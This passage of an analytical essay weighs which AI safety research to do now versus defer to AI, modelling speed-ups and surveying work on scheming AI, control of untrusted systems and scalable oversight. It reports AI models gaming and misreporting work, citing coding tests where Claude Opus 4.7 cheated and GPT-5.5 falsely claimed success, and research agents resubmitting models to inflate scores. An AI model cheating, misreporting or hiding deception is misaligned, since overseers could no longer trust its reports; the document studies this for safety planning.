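| 100x | 100 years' worth | 4.8% |
| 1,000x | 1,000 years' worth | 0.5% |

Present work can make up a large share of the total research and still not matter, because the total may be too small to solve the problem. Suppose the problem takes 12 years' worth of research. At 3x, five years of present work plus three years' worth from AI comes to only eight, so the problem remains unsolved. At 10x, AI contributes ten years' worth, which is enough only when added to the present work. At 1,000x, AI would do the whole job in under five days.

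Nobody knows how much research the problem will take, so suppose it could be anything from one to 10,000 years' worth, with each factor of ten equally likely. The chance that five years of present work make the difference is then about 11 per cent with a 3x speed-up, 4 per cent with 10x and 0.05 per cent with 1,000x. On the additive model, a very large speed-up does make most present research pointless if the window stays open for a year.

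### If capabilities progress sets the deadline

It is odd to assume a fixed window when the speed-up is very large. The same AI systems would probably be accelerating capabilities research too, and safety research comes too late once somebody has built a system that nobody can control. In that case the window closes after a certain amount of capabilities progress, however long that takes. If it closes after K years' worth, then

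Length of the window = K / capabilities speed-up

Safety research done in it = K × safety speed-up / capabilities speed-up

If the two speed-ups are equal, they cancel. With K = 3, AI systems do three years' worth of safety research whether the speed-up is 3x or 1,000x, so five years of present work make up 62.5 per cent of the total. The window shrinks from a year at 3x to 3.6 months at 10x and about a day at 1,000x.

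The ratio of the two speed-ups now matters more than their size. If safety research speeds up half as much as capabilities research, AI contributes 1.5 years' worth of safety research, and present work's share of the total rises to 77 per cent. If safety research speeds up twice as much, that share falls to 45 per cent.

The size of the speed-up matters again if any step takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose the speed-ups are equal, K is 3, and a company needs two weeks to set its AI systems to work on safety. The systems then complete about 2.9 years' worth of safety research at 3x and 2.6 at 10x. Above about 78x, the window closes before they start. A larger speed-up is therefore a reason to do more research beforehand, or at least to remove the two-week delay, whereas with a fixed window it was a reason to do less.

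A fixed window is realistic if someone delays capabilities development. A government might enforce a pause, or a leading developer might use up its lead on safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) allows a regulator to delay development by up to 12 months, based on an estimate that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If nobody slows down, the deadline depends on capabilities progress. Capabilities research could hardly continue at 1,000x for a whole year, since it would probably use up the available software improvements within days. The table's figure of 0.5 per cent therefore describes an unusual case in which capabilities research has stopped or run out of improvements while AI continues safety research at enormous speed.

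*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a more modest forecast from Greenblatt. He imagines AI making research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, with half the benefit lost to slow integration, safety precautions and the difficulty of accelerating safety work. This would add about six years' worth of research, an estimate he calls quite optimistic. If he is right, five years of work done beforehand would contribute nearly as much as everything AI adds.

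The calculations so far include only the total at the end, but AI systems could also do harm along the way. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe from every later system. Research done later may be more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date, but it can't reduce the dangers that came before it. If a regulator sets a maximum monthly risk, a pause that starts after the risk has exceeded that limit is too late.

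Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that more of a limited safety budget should generally be spent early in the takeoff, unless the productivity of safety research rises quickly. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and some of the improvement comes from the extra spending rather than its timing. Even so, the result shows that deferring safety research is a bet that productivity will rise fast enough to make up for the weaker protection in the meantime.

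### If human judgement multiplies AI research

Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts the additive model with a multiplicative one. In this model, human experts become something like the supervisors of AI graduate students. They choose the problems and judge the results, so AI research is only as useful as their understanding allows:

Useful output = q × AI research

Here q is the quality of human direction, where 1 means that none of the AI research is wasted. If present work raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 and the window again lasts a year, the improvement adds 0.3 years' worth of research at a 3x speed-up, one year's worth at 10x and 100 years' worth at 1,000x.

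The extra 100 years' worth is a 20 per cent gain on the 500 that AI would have produced anyway, and the gain is 20 per cent at every size of speed-up. If the total needed is again anywhere from one year's worth to 10,000, better direction determines whether AI reaches it about 2 per cent of the time, whether the speed-up is 3x or 1,000x. If capabilities progress sets the deadline, with K = 3 and equal speed-ups, the improvement adds 0.3 years' worth in every case. So even on the multiplicative model, a larger speed-up doesn't necessarily make good direction more valuable. Good direction does keep its value, whereas a stock of finished results loses most of its value if the window is fixed.

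The additive model is about right for a proof or a tested piece of software that a later AI system could also produce, because such work is just as useful whoever produced it. The multiplicative model is better for open-ended questions, where a plausible wrong answer can be hard to tell from a right one. One commenter on the post said language models were useful to them only on questions they could almost answer already, because only then could they spot mistakes. They suggested that a person's competence might even be a negative multiplier, in which case more AI research would leave that person worse off. This is one user's experience, but it fits the two case studies in which the original authors rejected the AI agents' results.

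Another commenter doubted that a shortage of human supervisors would hold research back "for very long". If researchers want AI to solve a particular problem, the commenter would rather they work on methods for overseeing powerful AI systems safely than learn more about the problem. Without such methods, the commenter argued, companies might be unable to use their best systems at all, and better oversight helps with everybody's problems. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that there is no scientific way to estimate the chance of catastrophe, so he questioned whether anyone could tell how much safer these methods made a system. He thought learning to estimate that chance would itself take fundamental research. The commenter answered that a safety team could at least compare two plans and say which worried it more.

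The value of learning to supervise AI systems depends heavily on how long they need supervisors. Suppose that at 1,000x human direction matters only for the first month of a one-year window, after which AI systems direct themselves perfectly. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds about eight years' worth of research to a total of more than 950, a gain of under 1 per cent, so learning to supervise would be nearly as pointless as stockpiling results.

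But the first month might determine how the other eleven go. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hoped-for process in which the first AI systems to take over safety work improve the trustworthiness and judgement of their successors, which then do the same for theirs. The first systems have to be good enough to start this process, though they need not be perfect. If they fall short, their successors could get worse instead of better, so a small improvement in human direction at the start could be worth far more than 1 per cent. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, is fairly confident that such a process is possible but unsure how hard it would be to start.

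### The conditions for deferral

Even if the speed-up is large, deferring research is justified only if the later AI systems are good at the particular task and people can rely on the results. Redwood Research stresses that AI systems which take over safety research must not be "scheming", or secretly working against the people who use them, and must do good work even where nobody can easily check it. Redwood Research guesses that, with a good start, such systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over other dangers. It nonetheless warns of "huge risks" in rushing the handover, and would much prefer to gain more time.

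AI systems speed up research less if people don't fully trust them. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra said that if companies have people check everything the AI systems produce, progress slows to the speed of the checking, but if they don't, they may give the systems the power to take over. Someone who expects a 100x speed-up but would insist on human approval of every step should plan for a much smaller one.

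Someone also has to assign AI systems to the deferred work. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the leading companies all say they will move much of their AI labour from speeding up AI to protecting against it once AI research is automated. But they could use the same labour to build more capable products, and competitors may not wait. A commenter on Byrnes's *"Endgame safety" for AGI* used made-up numbers to show how safety's share of the labour might fall. With three leading developers, one of them focused on safety, about a third of automated research might go to safety. If five less careful developers caught up over the next two years, the share could drop to an eighth. A researcher who defers a project is therefore relying on a company's future priorities as well as its technology.

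The work must also be able to wait. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI becomes able to do science in general only late in an intelligence explosion, when much of the time for safety research has gone. Byrnes argues that researchers at that stage will know more about the systems they have to make safe, but will be very rushed. New concepts can take years to develop, and longer to gain acceptance. Early results can also influence which kind of AI developers build. A flaw discovered at the last minute might force developers to abandon their whole approach with no time to start again. He accepts that some safety work has to wait for the final systems, and objects only to shifting effort to that stage from work that people can do now.

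Deferring a project makes sense when nobody needs it soon, AI will be able to do it without much preparation, and doing it now would keep researchers from something more urgent. It also requires that the AI systems arrive in time, that they are capable enough, that people can trust them, and that somebody assigns them to the project. If each of these four conditions has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all of them hold only 41 per cent of the time. In the other 59 per cent, the project doesn't get done properly, whether the speed-up is 3x or 1,000x.

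A small trial can show whether the conditions are likely to hold before a research team commits to waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a similar choice for companies deciding when to adopt AI. Faster expected progress can make waiting or running a pilot better than adopting AI fully today, but immediate adoption can still be the better choice if it teaches the company enough or already pays well. A research team could likewise give today's AI systems a small piece of a project it is thinking of deferring. If the team can't tell whether the results are right, it has found a problem that faster AI research would not solve by itself.

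## Which safety projects gain or lose value as the expected speed-up grows?

A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* proposed prioritizing three kinds of safety work now, based on what AI will be able to do later. The first is problems that people have to solve before AI can do research safely and usefully, such as how to check its results. The second is policy and very conceptual questions, which AI will be slow to accelerate. The third is problems that a few years of hard work could turn into something AI can accelerate, such as the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to explain how neural networks behave. Under this proposal, other safety work can probably wait.

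How much safety research can wait depends on the size of the speed-up. We can compare projects by assuming that safety research becomes 1.5, 10 or 1,000 times faster two years from now, and that capabilities research speeds up with it.

### Experiments that are mostly engineering

Many safety experiments mostly involve writing code, preparing data and running training jobs. Excluding computing time, a six-month project like this would take four months with a 1.5x speed-up, about two and a half weeks at 10x and under five hours at 1,000x. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests writing a detailed plan for such a project and leaving the rest to AI agents, unless other projects depend on it. It gives ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing ways to contain untrusted AI systems, as an example of an exception.

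AI agents can already do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their scores. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

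Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison was unfair because the agents tried about 150 methods per problem, while the humans could not revise theirs. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although the $960 excludes the cost of the chips.

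If AI is expected to speed up research by 1.5x, a team should start a useful six-month engineering project now, since waiting two years would save only two months of work. At 10x, the same project would later take less than three weeks, so the team needs a reason to want the result early. For example, the result might protect people who use today's systems or show which of several research directions is a dead end. At 1,000x, needing the result early is the only reason to start now, because the project would take almost no labour later.

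A five-day test still takes five days however large the speed-up, unless the system being tested also runs faster. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, and finding them reliably could take many long runs.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside AI systems, for instance which internal components make a model refuse a request. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay from a writing programme at Redwood, gives a reason to be cautious about postponing this research, even though much of it is engineering. A few years ago, many researchers entered the field with methods that could explain perhaps 40 to 60 per cent of some behaviour. The results looked interesting, but what matters for safety may only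 show up once a method explains 99 per cent or more. The work wasn't wrong, but it made the field seem to be progressing faster than it was. The field changed course partly because other researchers objected.

At 10x, AI could produce such results ten times faster, while people would still raise the objections at human speed. Agreement on what counts as a good explanation would then add far more than another interpretability experiment. For example, a team might train a hidden goal into a model and accept only methods that find it. AI agents could then compete to find better methods, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. At 1,000x, a company without such a test could collect decades' worth of papers within days and still not know whether its systems were safe.

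An interpretability tool that already works when the speed-up begins also gains value, because it could help people decide whether to trust the AI systems about to take over the research. At 1,000x, they would have little time to find out by other means.

### Checking research that AI has done

A laboratory that produces 100 studies a year needs about one full-time reviewer if each study takes two days to check. It would need about ten reviewers with a 10x speed-up and about a thousand with a 1,000x speed-up. Even these estimates assume that reviewers can tell good research from bad.

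*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-produced safety research could leave people confident and badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid, but they are much worse at judging what test results together imply about a more powerful system, and releasing the system to find out would be unsafe. AI systems learn to produce research that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a human would be unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested.

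Current systems also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues found less cheating among their research agents, with a monitor catching it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, though the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

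More research does not correct an error that all of it shares. Suppose a safe AI system would always pass each of ten studies, while a scheming one would pass each half the time. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent chance of scheming and treats the studies as independent should lower it to about 0.1 per cent after ten passes. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption, and that a scheming system would therefore pass every one, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 9 per cent. Passing ten thousand more studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9 per cent, so a very large speed-up could produce many more studies without making anyone safer.

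Researchers hope to deal with these problems through scalable oversight, methods for supervising work that people can't fully judge by themselves. One method breaks a hard judgement into easier parts. Another has two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will still need difficult judgements, and that existing methods can't reliably combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Some of the work they propose can start now. For example, researchers could have non-experts judge questions that experts can already answer, and see which methods bring the non-experts closer to the right answers. They could also have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check.

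At 1.5x, better checking is useful but not urgent, because people can still read most of what AI produces. At 10x, it probably gains more than any other technical work, since nearly everything else that AI does for safety depends on it. According to Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, if AI can accelerate capabilities research but people can't use it for safety, a few slow human researchers would have to keep up with vast numbers of AI systems, or somebody would have to hold capabilities back. At 1,000x, any checking method that requires a person to read each result would be almost useless, so one that avoids this would be extremely valuable, but only if it were ready when the speed-up began.

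### Tests, benchmarks and research proposals

Chen and colleagues' agents could work alone because people had already chosen the benchmarks. To test whether human ideas also helped, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When a problem is already measurable, people seem to contribute more by building the benchmark than by suggesting approaches.

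AI may be able to build tests too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent create benchmarks for AI research skills and varied how much human help it got. They wanted low scores, because a benchmark that models already pass reveals little, but the tasks also had to be fair. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in creating the tasks, scored as follows:

| Help given to the agent | Judging whether authors have answered their reviewers | Avoiding research ideas that have already failed |
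|---|---|---|
| One sentence on what to test | 83 | 91 |
| A detailed specification and chosen sources | 66 | 84 |

Opus 5 scored 98 on the benchmark the agent built when it had no help and chose its own subject. The evidence is limited, since each benchmark had only ten tasks and the unaided agent was working on a different subject. Still, the detailed help made both benchmarks harder. Automated reviewers also found basic flaws in some of the agent's drafts, such as supporting files that gave away the answers and coding tasks that used bugs so well known that models had probably memorised the solutions.

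At a 10x speed-up, good tests gain value because each one can be used to guide a great deal of AI labour. A flawed test also does more damage, because its flaws affect all the research optimised against it. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so they used three to five for each problem. At 1,000x, AI might get everything it can out of a fixed test within hours, so the tests most worth preparing would be hard to game or would cover failures too rare or too new for anyone to have measured. At 1.5x, a test is worth about as much as it is now, and people have time to repair it.

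A research proposal written for AI also directs future labour and takes less time to prepare. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that proposals shouldn't devote much space to technique. Kirgis and colleagues' results are a better guide to what to include. Their agents had six days and $3,000 of model credits for each question and did all the engineering, but both papers were rejected. The agents proposed sensible directions, much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents mostly added caveats.

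A useful proposal would therefore specify how much data the project needs, what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Even that might not be enough, because the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. Such a proposal should still be better than telling AI to "do alignment research", which *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* calls a bad plan.

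If AI speeds up research by 1.5x, people will still carry out most projects themselves, so detailed proposals for AI systems to carry out are worth little. At 10x, a week spent on a proposal could save a team six months of work. At 1,000x, an AI system that can do the same project in five hours can probably write better proposals than people can. Human proposals might then influence only the first few days, although those days could matter a great deal.

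### Byrnes's case against waiting

Conceptual theory is work on identifying the right questions, such as what it would mean for an AI system to have a goal. Byrnes opposes leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, and considers this especially risky for conceptual work. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he also objects to bringing that final period forward so that the work can start sooner. He argues that bringing it forward by several years would be like putting every safety researcher into hibernation for those years.

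Byrnes argues against waiting mainly because much safety work takes calendar time, and hiring ten times as many people does not make it ten times faster. Before a new concept gains acceptance, researchers must refine the arguments, gather evidence and learn how to teach it. He suggests that evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance only after some stubborn opponents had died. If safety turns out to require complex software tools, designing, building and debugging them will also take time. Recruitment is slow too, because a field that hires very quickly has to take people who know less and need more training.

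In the final rush, with a less careful competitor perhaps close behind, researchers may detect that a system is deceptive without knowing how to correct it. They might apply a fix that only makes the system better at hiding its deception.

Byrnes is writing about adding people, but AI could also make each researcher think faster. The difference can be written as

Project time = calendar time + (serial thought + divisible work / researchers) / thinking speed

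Serial thought is work in which each step depends on the last. A project might require one year to win people over, four years of serial thought and five years of work that a team can divide up. One researcher would need ten years. Ten researchers would still need 5.5 years, as Byrnes's argument implies, but one researcher who thought ten times as fast would need only 1.9. A thousand researchers thinking a thousand times as fast would need just over a year, nearly all of it spent winning people over.

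Byrnes's argument therefore applies most strongly to consensus, recruitment and institutions. It applies to concepts only if AI turns out to be bad at conceptual work, or if the best ideas come from people or systems that think differently from one another. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, raises the second possibility in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that extra researchers help only as far as a field can divide their work and combine the results. He expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But today's copies also share the same biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

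Some theory benefits from waiting. A commenter who strongly agreed with Byrnes pointed out that safety researchers also need new systems to study. The commenter wrote that safety research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, but thought the field was very far from that point.

At a 1.5x speed-up, theory that looks worthwhile is worth starting now, because AI will not shorten it much. At 10x, the mistakes that Kirgis and colleagues found are a reason not to leave theory to AI, since it relies heavily on the kind of judgement their agents lacked. At 1,000x, doing theory now would save negligible labour later, so the case for it depends on whether it can influence what AI does next.

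### Unfinished theory as a guide for AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Nesov argues that research can be worth doing even if humans have no hope of finishing it before AI takes over the work. Partial progress makes a research direction clear enough for people to hand it to AI and ask for more. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov has in mind subjects such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to pursue goals, which might not become practical for decades at human speed.

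Nesov's argument depends on early human work sending AI in a better direction, not on saving labour, because a five-year head start saves only six months at 10x and under two days at 1,000x. The benefit of a better direction could grow with the speed-up, since an AI system that starts out in the wrong direction at 1,000x could do centuries of misguided research within months.

Chen and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that existing research influences the research that AI agents do. Almost all (98 per cent) of the agents' methods for making a model less likely to give in to users built on the same published approach. The agents achieved 29 per cent of the possible improvement in a run where they could first read a survey of the literature, and 21 per cent in a run where they could not. A single run of each kind doesn't prove much, but the result is what Nesov would predict.

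It also supports one commenter's objection to his post, that if today's theory is mistaken, AI might pursue and entrench the mistake. The commenter suggested leaving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods and how to verify results.

The commenter's main objection was opportunity cost. If powerful AI is only months or a few years away, abstract theory takes time away from work on today's systems or on government policy. The commenter guessed that this makes long-term research about a tenth as useful. Nesov shows that a half-finished theory is better than no theory, but a researcher has to compare it with her other options. The commenter also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have spent years on theory would welcome a reason to continue. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it's wrong.

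Someone must also provide the computing power to continue the research. One commenter expected company leaders to decide whether to provide it, in which case theorists should spend more effort on winning credibility. Another replied that models nearly as good as the best usually become public quickly, so outsiders could run the research themselves. Others doubted that this would last, because companies might keep more of their chips for their own research or stop selling models that had become too dangerous or too profitable to share. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* considers an extreme case, in which the best path to safety is infra-Bayesianism, a highly abstract theory of how an agent should learn and decide. Companies would be unlikely to devote all their automated safety research to it, so theorists might do better to find a similar approach that companies would accept.

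This dispute matters more as the speed-up grows. If outsiders get each model 90 days late, they are four and a half months of research behind at 1.5x and two and a half years behind at 10x. At 1,000x, they would probably get access only after the important decisions had been made. A theorist who expects a very large speed-up should therefore care a great deal about whether a leading company takes her work seriously.

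### Training researchers and building institutions

The researchers in Chen and colleagues' study had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. If someone began gaining that experience when a 10x speed-up started, the field would make 25 years of progress at its earlier pace before they finished. Researchers therefore have to be trained before the speed-up starts, and the speed-up affects which skills are worth learning.

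At 1.5x, AI safety needs much the same range of people as it does today. At 10x, skill at running routine experiments loses value, while skill at recognising a weak result or a hopeless approach gains value. A commenter on Nesov's post foresees a period when AI systems are excellent at engineering but poor at managing research, and companies urgently need experts to supervise them. People without a track record or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs. At 1,000x, a few people in the right positions at the start could be extremely important, but the need for them might disappear within weeks.

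The larger the expected speed-up, the more of a current safety project's value comes from the people it trains rather than from what it discovers, at least until AI no longer needs human direction. When a commenter asked Gietelink Oldenziel whether training people is already the more important of the two, he answered that both seem important.

Policy and institution building are even harder to speed up. AI may be able to draft a law in minutes, but legislators still have to debate it, officials have to learn how to enforce it, and companies and governments have to trust one another enough to cooperate. If passing a law takes two years, AI research advances by three years' worth in that time at 1.5x and by 20 years' worth at 10x. At 1,000x, AI research would probably run out of easy improvements long before the law passed. Byrnes also expects AI development to become harder to delay once many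 powerful organisations can see that they are close to succeeding.

Some kinds of early policy work gain value as the expected speed-up grows. At 10x, a detailed rule about today's models would soon be out of date, but a regulator that already had expert staff, access to the companies and the power to act within days would remain useful. At 1,000x, only powers and relationships that existed beforehand would be of much use, and even responding within several days might be too slow.

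### Work that others will do anyway

Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that a project can be very valuable and still not need another researcher. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes a major industry before it can cause a catastrophe. Companies run into milder versions of many safety problems and have commercial reasons to solve them, so people who worry about catastrophe should try to predict which problems the companies will neglect. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. Most safety research comes from people who were already worried, so they have to do the obvious work as well.

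Shlegeris gives the example of having AI systems debate each other to help people judge their answers. He used to think only safety researchers would come up with this. He later decided that companies would use simple versions of it anyway, and that the researchers' real contribution was to find where such methods would stop working.

The value that an extra researcher adds can be estimated roughly as

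Value added = value of the project × chance that nobody else would do it in time

If a project is worth 10 and there is a 90 per cent chance that others will do it anyway, doing it adds an expected value of only 1. A project worth 3 that others have a 20 per cent chance of doing adds 2.4, so it is the better choice even though it is worth less.

Companies will probably keep working on problems like the ten in Chen and colleagues' study without much encouragement. Those problems already had public benchmarks, two of the study's three authors were affiliated with Anthropic, and customers dislike models that invent facts or follow instructions hidden in a web page. Companies have less reason to prepare for failures that will appear only in more capable systems, so an extra researcher is likely to add more by working on those.

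With a 1.5x speed-up, companies have years to notice new problems and respond. If the speed-up is 1,000x, there may be no time to respond to a problem that first appears during takeoff, so even obvious work might not get done unless somebody started it in advance. But companies can start on problems that are already visible before the speed-up arrives. AI in 2026 is a large industry that already studies many of its own failures, so Shlegeris's description of a slow takeoff fits the present fairly well, even if progress later becomes very fast.

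### The projects compared

These ratings compare the value of doing each kind of work now with its value if no speed-up were coming. They are rough judgements for someone who expects the speed-up in two years, and they don't yet account for what others will do.

| Kind of work | 1.5x | 10x | 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-heavy experiments | About the same | Much lower, unless someone needs the result early | Almost none, except for early warnings and slow experiments |
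| Interpretability | About the same | Lower for routine experiments, higher for tests of what counts as an explanation | High only for tools and tests that already work |
| Checking AI-produced research | Slightly higher | Much higher | Very high if people needn't read every result, otherwise almost none |
| Tests and benchmarks | About the same | Higher | High only if hard to game, or if they cover rare or new failures |
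| Research proposals for AI | Slightly higher, but still low | Much higher | Uncertain, and probably limited to the first few days |
| Conceptual theory | About the same | Somewhat lower for finished results, higher for guiding AI | Almost none as saved labour, possibly very high as guidance |
| Training researchers | About the same | Higher for judgement, lower for routine skills | Very high for a few people, perhaps only for weeks |
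| Policy and institution building | Slightly higher | Higher, especially for flexible powers | Very high if in place beforehand and able to act fast, otherwise almost none |

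## Will safety research speed up as much as capabilities research?

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster but safety research only four times faster. Suppose also that, without any speed-up, it would take three years of capabilities research to build a system that nobody can control. With the speed-up, it takes 3.6 months. Safety researchers get 1.2 years' worth of work done in that time, which is 60 per cent less than the three years' worth they would have done without any speed-up.

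In this example, capabilities progress sets the deadline, so the total safety research done before it depends on the ratio of the safety speed-up to the capabilities speed-up, not on how large the two speed-ups are. That ratio is 0.4. If both kinds of research sped up by 2x, it would be 1, and safety researchers would be better off. The ratio matters less if something else, such as a government ban, sets the deadline.

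The size of the speed-up still affects how long a developer would have to wait for safety research to catch up. If making the system safe also takes three years' worth of research, that research takes nine months at 4x. With capabilities research at 10x, the developer would have to wait 5.4 months after it could have built the system. At 100x and 40x the ratio is the same, but the wait is only about 16 days. Improving the ratio also shortens the wait. If safety research sped up by 8x instead of 4x while capabilities research stayed at 10x, the wait would fall from 5.4 months to 27 days.

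### Wehner's forecast

Most forecasts treat AI research as a single field, so they can't be used to estimate how much safety research will speed up relative to capabilities research. Wehner tried to predict which areas of AI research will reach a 10x speed-up first. In the bad scenario, capabilities research reaches 10x in 2030 and safety research in 2032, by which time capabilities researchers have made 20 years' worth of progress. In the good scenario, capabilities progress depends mainly on adding computing power, so AI labour speeds it up only a little, and AI solves important safety problems first. Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to reach 10x before safety research does.

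The forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI could speed up more easily, and gave the factors different weights. The table shows the average scores and how much each factor adds to the gap between them:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
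| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Plenty of data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
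| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

The two factors with the most weight almost cancel out. Safety researchers get much worse feedback, but they depend less on computing power, so extra labour helps them more. Most of the remaining gap comes from insight, sabotage and commercial incentives. Wehner would have needed to more than double the weight on computing power to reverse the result.

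The individual areas overlap:

| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 5.78 | Training and running models efficiently | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training methods | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |

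Pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, is the exception among the capabilities areas. It scores lower than three of the five safety areas because experiments on it need so much computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest because it relies on insight and researchers find it very hard to tell whether they are making progress.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and acknowledges its weaknesses. The weights and scores are uncertain, and many of the scores combine Wehner's judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The forecast leaves out how easily researchers can divide up the work, where people would slow it down, what partial automation would do, and whether researchers would move between fields. A general advance in AI might also speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter. The scores only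 rank the areas, so a gap of 1.24 points doesn't show whether a 10x speed-up in capabilities research would come with a 9x or a 2x speed-up in safety research.

One commenter objected to the forecast's middling allowance for sabotage, arguing that AI systems will either be scheming or not, so the allowance fits neither case. Wehner agreed that a better model would separate the two cases, but pointed out that the conclusion holds without the sabotage factor. Removing it shrinks the gap from 1.24 points to 0.94. The objection matters more for the ratio itself, which could be close to 1 if the AI systems doing the research are honest and close to zero if they are not.

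A commenter also questioned whether capabilities research will keep its advantage in feedback. Once AI systems can do week-long tasks, the commenter argued, finding out whether a change has improved them may take weeks as well. Researchers would then have to speed up their tests or find a substitute. In pre-training, they already have a substitute, which is to measure how well the model predicts text. Efficiency research doesn't need one, because it aims to get the same capability with fewer resources. Safety researchers have always used substitutes, because directly testing whether an AI system would seize power means giving it the chance. The commenter thought many of these substitutes were relatively quick. Chen and colleagues worry instead that slow tests for the harder failures will make safety improve more slowly than capability.

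### Reasons to expect a gap, and reasons not to

Bowkis and colleagues explain that feedback is much worse in safety research because safety researchers most want to know whether a powerful system will do harm once people are using it, and they can't safely wait to find out. Capabilities researchers can train a model, test it, change the training and try again. In most sciences, mistakes eventually come to light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists gave up the idea because of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If AI researchers wrongly believe a system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

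Some people think safety research will always be harder to automate than capabilities research, however much effort goes into it. They argue that companies can always check capabilities research against revenue or chip production and can recover from a failed attempt, whereas safety research has no comparable measure and a failure might be final. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that AI's work is also hard to evaluate in other fields, including capabilities research. This could slow capabilities down, and it would give companies strong commercial reasons to solve the problem. But a solution that works well enough for products might not be reliable enough for safety research, where one mistake could be catastrophic.

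Safety research also seems to need more conceptual insight. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides alignment research into four kinds of work:

- carrying out experiments that somebody has already specified, which AI should do almost entirely within 6 to 12 months;
- open-ended technical work within a known field, such as designing a new test;
- formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, and which AI might make about twice as fast within 18 months;
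- deciding which research is worth doing, which AI will probably automate last.

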